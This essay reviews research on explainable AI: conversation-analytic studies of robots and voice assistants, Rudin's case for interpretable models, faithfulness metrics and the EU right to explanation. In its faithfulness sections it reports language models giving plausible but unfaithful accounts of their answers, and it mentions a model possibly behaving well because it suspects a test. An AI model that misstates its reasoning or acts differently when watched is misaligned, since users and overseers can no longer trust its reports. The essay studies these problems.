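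One recording is enough to show that a pedestrian can mistake a robot's braking for courtesy, and a designer who had assumed otherwise ought to take notice. Other researchers can also dispute the reading of a fragment, at least partly, because the dataset *Voice interfaces in everyday life* makes the anonymised transcripts from the Echo paper available and some of the street video is public. However, the authors chose which fragments to present, so a critic can check their reading of a fragment more easily than their decision to include it.

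The argument works less well for the machines, because a software update could change how a robot brakes overnight, whereas pedestrians have long followed and overtaken one another. The papers also sometimes make claims about frequency, which a few cases can't support. Pelikan and colleagues call brief adjustments and near-indifference the most common response to robots. Fischer and colleagues write that only a minority of the 883 requests to the Echo went as smoothly as their simplest example. Both claims are plausible, and the researchers could have checked the second by counting, but neither paper gives a count. Pelikan and colleagues also report "many such instances" of trouble like the abrupt stop at the floor markings, but a council deciding whether to allow the robots would want to know how many.

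## What explainable AI can answer, and where the views part

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to work out what its software had done, which nobody at the scene could have told them. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and labelled her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each new label it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path.

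Much of explainable AI is for people who, like the investigators, need to know what caused an output and cannot settle it by agreeing among themselves. International rules for cars that keep their own lane now require a recorder that logs when the system takes over, asks the driver to take control or starts an emergency manoeuvre. After a crash, investigators could tell from the log whether the driver or the system was in control, but they would still need the manufacturer's data to find out why the software mislabelled a pedestrian.

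### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to the common practice of building a second, simpler model to explain a complicated or secret one. If the second model matched the first exactly, nobody would need the first. So the second model must be wrong somewhere, and a judge who knows that it agrees with the first 90% of the time cannot tell whether her case is in the other 10%.

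The second model can also match the original's outputs while using different information. Some US courts use software to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Suppose the software uses age and criminal record but not race. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model could use race to reproduce many of the predictions and give the false explanation that one of them was made because the defendant is black. Rudin suspects that journalists at ProPublica made this kind of mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary program.

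Rudin's remedy is to use a model that people can read in the first place. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistyped 1% of those inputs, more than half the forms would contain an error. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is. Rudin thinks many judges may not know this, though they could see it at once in a model with three rules.

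Her case is strongest for data that fits in a table. She is hopeful about images, but the language models that people now ask for explanations are far more complex than a set of three rules.

Albert and colleagues cite Rudin in support of using transparent models to explain black boxes, but she wants institutions to replace the black boxes. Her proposal is easier to reconcile with the view that people explain things together. If a model consisted of three rules, a defendant's lawyer and a judge could work through them in court, and whatever they said to each other, they would have the real model in front of them.

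### Explanation as a social process

For *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), Tim Miller surveyed more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology, on how people explain things to one another. He concluded that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and that they expect one or two causes out of the many that contributed. The loan applicant in the earlier example might be asking why the bank refused her when it lent to her sister, or why it refused her this year when it accepted her last year. Her missed payment could explain the change since last year but not the difference from her sister, who may have missed a payment too. Miller also found that people get more from causes than from probabilities, which counts against the "confidence 94%" on the till.

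Miller describes the social part of explaining as a transfer of knowledge, which the explainer adapts to what they think the other person believes. A conversation analyst would look at what the two people did rather than guess at their beliefs. Miller's version is easier to build, since a program can keep a list of what it has already told the user. But he limits it to answers to "why?" questions and leaves out explaining what a remark meant, which is what Danielle wanted from her French teacher.

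Katharina Rohlfing and her colleagues at TRR 318, the research centre run from Paderborn and Bielefeld, give the recipient a larger role. According to the centre's glossary, *Sprache für die Beschreibung von Erklärprozessen*, the partners in co-construction also negotiate what needs explaining and what form of understanding they are after. The applicant might begin by asking the clerk why the bank refused her, then discover that she instead needs to know when to apply again. The glossary also defines two things that researchers at the centre want to program: "monitoring", in which each partner checks how the explanation is going, and a "partner model", the explainer's picture of what the other person knows.

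Hendrik Buschmeier of Bielefeld co-wrote the 2023 abstract and is the first author of *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, which aims to make understanding measurable, so the two texts do not come from separate camps.

Making Systems Answer, a University of Edinburgh project led by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, focused more on who owes the explanation. It was part of the same UKRI programme as the TAS Hub. Its researchers studied "responsibility gaps", cases where a system does harm and no single person seems to have had enough control to take the blame. They argued that the people affected should still get an answer, and looked at how to design systems that help someone give one. By this standard, a clerk who explains a refusal well but has no power to review it has done only part of the job.

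### Can explainability be measured across settings?

The authors of the 2023 abstract did not want a general metric, as Horizon's notice makes clear. The best evidence that one is possible comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 language models on questions about health, business and ethics, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. An observer then predicted what the model would say about a slightly different case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is

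(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If the observer gets 70% right without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to about 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average.

A single score can therefore cover quite different subjects, as long as the purpose is always to predict the model's behaviour. However, the observers were five other language models. A patient might get much less out of the same text, or might want it for something other than prediction. Mayne and colleagues also note that the score depends on the choice of observers and neighbouring cases.

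*Forms of Understanding* instead separates comprehension, or knowing that something is so, from "enabledness", or knowing how to do something. Each can be shallow or deep. In one example, a short program prints the song "99 Bottles". Someone with shallow enabledness could make it start at 77, while someone with deep enabledness could fix the line that prints "1 bottles". A teacher could test for either. The categories apply to other subjects, but someone has to write a new test each time and decide which kind of understanding the person needed. That seems compatible with rejecting a general metric. Even Rudin, whose standards are technical, says interpretability can have no all-purpose definition.

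Technical scores can also vary with the setting. *Lie to Me* (2026), a paper on whether models' stated reasoning is faithful, cites a finding that faithfulness depends jointly on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

Researchers could settle much of this by ranking two designs with a score like Mayne's and then testing both with shoppers, technicians and patients. If the higher-scoring design nearly always helped people more, a general metric would be useful even if it missed much of what happens between people and the design. The umbrella message suited the technician but misled the shopper, which suggests that the ranking would sometimes reverse.

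### Can an explanation satisfy everyone present and still be false?

*Can AI explain AI?* (Klowait, Erofeeva and colleagues, 2024) uses conversation analysis to study recordings of 77 people in 29 sessions as they tried to understand a simulation. In the simulation, cats learned over many generations to dodge falling hotdogs, and sliders changed the settings. Beside it was Pythia, a chatbot that the team had built on GPT-4 and given information about the simulation.

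The reset button restored the default settings and restarted the simulation, but two participants, Ali and Zoe, had decided that it locked in the settings they chose. Ali pressed it and quickly moved the sliders back to where she wanted them, and Zoe said "now it works". People in several other sessions wrongly concluded that they could train the cats with the mouse or the arrow keys.

Klowait and colleagues argue that the researchers' knowledge of the system "should not be seen as privileged" in studying such an encounter. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe how Ali and Zoe made sense of the screen. But if they had been adjusting a hospital ventilator, what the button did would have mattered more than what they agreed it did.

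Language models are another source of false explanations, since they can give reasons that had little to do with their answers. Such explanations lack *faithfulness*, the degree to which a stated explanation matches what caused the output. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it carried straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to carry straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Among the models for which they give figures, 6% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

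Such cases are hard to catch by reading. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compared two steps in a model's written reasoning where the model checked its earlier work. The steps looked much alike, but one made no difference to the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. The study did not test human readers.

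People also have trouble judging whether an answer is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people difficult exam problems with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Their figures imply that people accepted about 54% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 57% when they saw an argument for the answer, and 47% when they saw arguments for and against it. Palod and colleagues conclude that a model's reasoning also persuades people whether or not the answer is correct, but their figures imply that people who saw it accepted about 53% of the wrong answers, no more than those who saw no explanation. With 25 people in each group, most of these differences could be due to chance. The study also doesn't measure faithfulness, because a wrong answer can come with an accurate account of how the model reached it.

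The surest way to check an explanation is to change the supposed cause and run the system again. The result does not depend on whether anyone finds the explanation convincing. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, did this with a model called Gemma, which in 26 of 30 attempts had misdescribed the range of numbers a piece of code would produce. They suspected that the names "max" and "min" in the code had caused the error. When they changed the names to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in one of 30 attempts.

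Such checks have limits, since nobody can make a clean edit to find out whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected a test. Karvonen and colleagues hoped that tools for reading a model's internal activity might help in such cases, but none of the three they tried made the results of their experiments easier to predict.

Reeves has not said what an analyst should do about an explanation that works but is false. He could reply, consistently with his view, that a recording shows whether people accepted an explanation, while a test like Karvonen's shows whether it was true. The remaining dispute is largely about whether to call what Ali and Zoe had an explanation.

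### Does the situated view cover people who are not there?

The 2023 abstract is about a system and the person using it. But a loan applicant may never have used the bank's system, and a regulator may get involved a year later.

European law gives some of these people a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who had failed an automated credit check for a phone contract of about ten euros a month. The court held that, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. The ruling thus requires the explanation to be faithful and to make sense to her. An explanation of how different data would have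 changed the result is close to Miller's contrasts, and a company could check it the way Karvonen and colleagues checked theirs.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of some decisions made with high-risk systems. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so for now the GDPR ruling is the firmer basis for claiming an explanation.

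Reeves has not replied to this objection either. His view allows the answer that absent people encounter an explanation in situations of their own. For example, the applicant takes her letter to an adviser, and the regulator goes through the file with colleagues. People also explain things before anyone asks. emcawiki's *CHI2022-Explainability-in-action*, a workshop proposal with Saul Albert as its contact, mentions explanations that speakers design in advance to deal with likely resistance, and a refusal letter is much like these.

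This is a good account of how people use a file, but it doesn't cover what the file must contain. The bank must decide what to record before it knows who will ask or what they will want to know. If it never stored the inputs to the decision, even skilful conversation won't recover them. The Edinburgh researchers would add that someone with the authority to change the decision has to be there to answer.

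The field studies of voice assistants and street robots covered people who were near the machine, so they can't show how well the situated view works here. A researcher could follow one refusal from the letter to the complaint and then to the regulator, and see which questions people could answer from the file and which they had to work out between them.

### Can it guide design?

Reeves is cautious about turning studies into designs, though he and Porcheron have offered designers some advice. Designers could also use material in the workshop proposal. For instance, when a listener says "huh?", the speaker usually repeats everything, but when the listener asks "where?", the speaker may give only the missing place. A system that recognized the difference could answer more briefly.

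Letting users ask a chatbot follow-up questions may not meet the objection. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) criticise much of the work on conversational explanation for treating conversation as a way to deliver a finished explanation. In one of their scenarios, which are based on earlier research, an AI tutor gives a student called Kimi the same correct explanation of an algebra problem three times, although her trouble is misreading which term to isolate first. A friendlier tone wouldn't help her, because the explanation doesn't address that misreading.

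In another example, David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It reminds him that he said he is travelling with a child and likes the outdoors, and this satisfies him. He cannot tell whether those remarks affected the recommendation or whether the assistant used them only to justify it afterwards. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a paper on models' accounts of their own answers, raises the same worry that an explanation can be convincing but unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. An assistant that remembers the conversation has more details to draw on to make any reason sound right.

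In recordings by Klowait and colleagues, a chatbot called Pythia does more than deliver an explanation. It explained the simulation's mutation rate to two men, Wes and Dan, and asked whether they understood the role of mutation in such programs. Dan laughed and wondered aloud whether they dared to say so. They typed that they did "to some extent" and asked it to elaborate. Their doubts shaped what they asked for next, which is roughly what Albert and colleagues say an explanation needs.

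In a less successful session, a woman wondered whether the AI was playing for the hotdogs or the cats, and her husband asked Pythia which it wanted to win. Pythia replied that it had no preferences and that the point was to watch the cats improve. She read out the part about the cats improving and concluded that the AI "plays for cats". Klowait and colleagues infer that a chatbot becomes an explainer only when people treat it as one. Pythia took 10 to 30 seconds to reply and never spoke first, so it didn't step in when Ali and Zoe misunderstood the reset button.

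The delay reflects the technology of 2023. Noticing a mistake that nobody has asked about is harder, because the system needs to follow what people are doing, and the photocopier Suchman studied failed at that. Researchers at Paderborn and Bielefeld are working on this problem. They have studied explanation between people on a fair scale. *Exploring the Semantic Dialogue Patterns of Explanations* (Fisher, Robrecht and colleagues, 2023), for example, analysed 51 game explanations in German. Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2* page describes a project, running from 2026 to 2029, that will build a system that looks for signs of understanding in a person's speech and behaviour and adapts its explanation.

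If that works, it will be hard to argue that the situated view offers only criticism. A system that changes what it explains because someone looks puzzled does much more than deliver an explanation, though what it says could still be false. A fair trial would give one group a fixed explanation and another a chatbot with the same facts, then test what each group could do a week later. The researchers would also have to check the chatbot's claims against the system it was explaining. If the chatbot group did better and the chatbot's claims were accurate, the complaint about one-size-fits-all explanations would no longer apply to systems of that kind.
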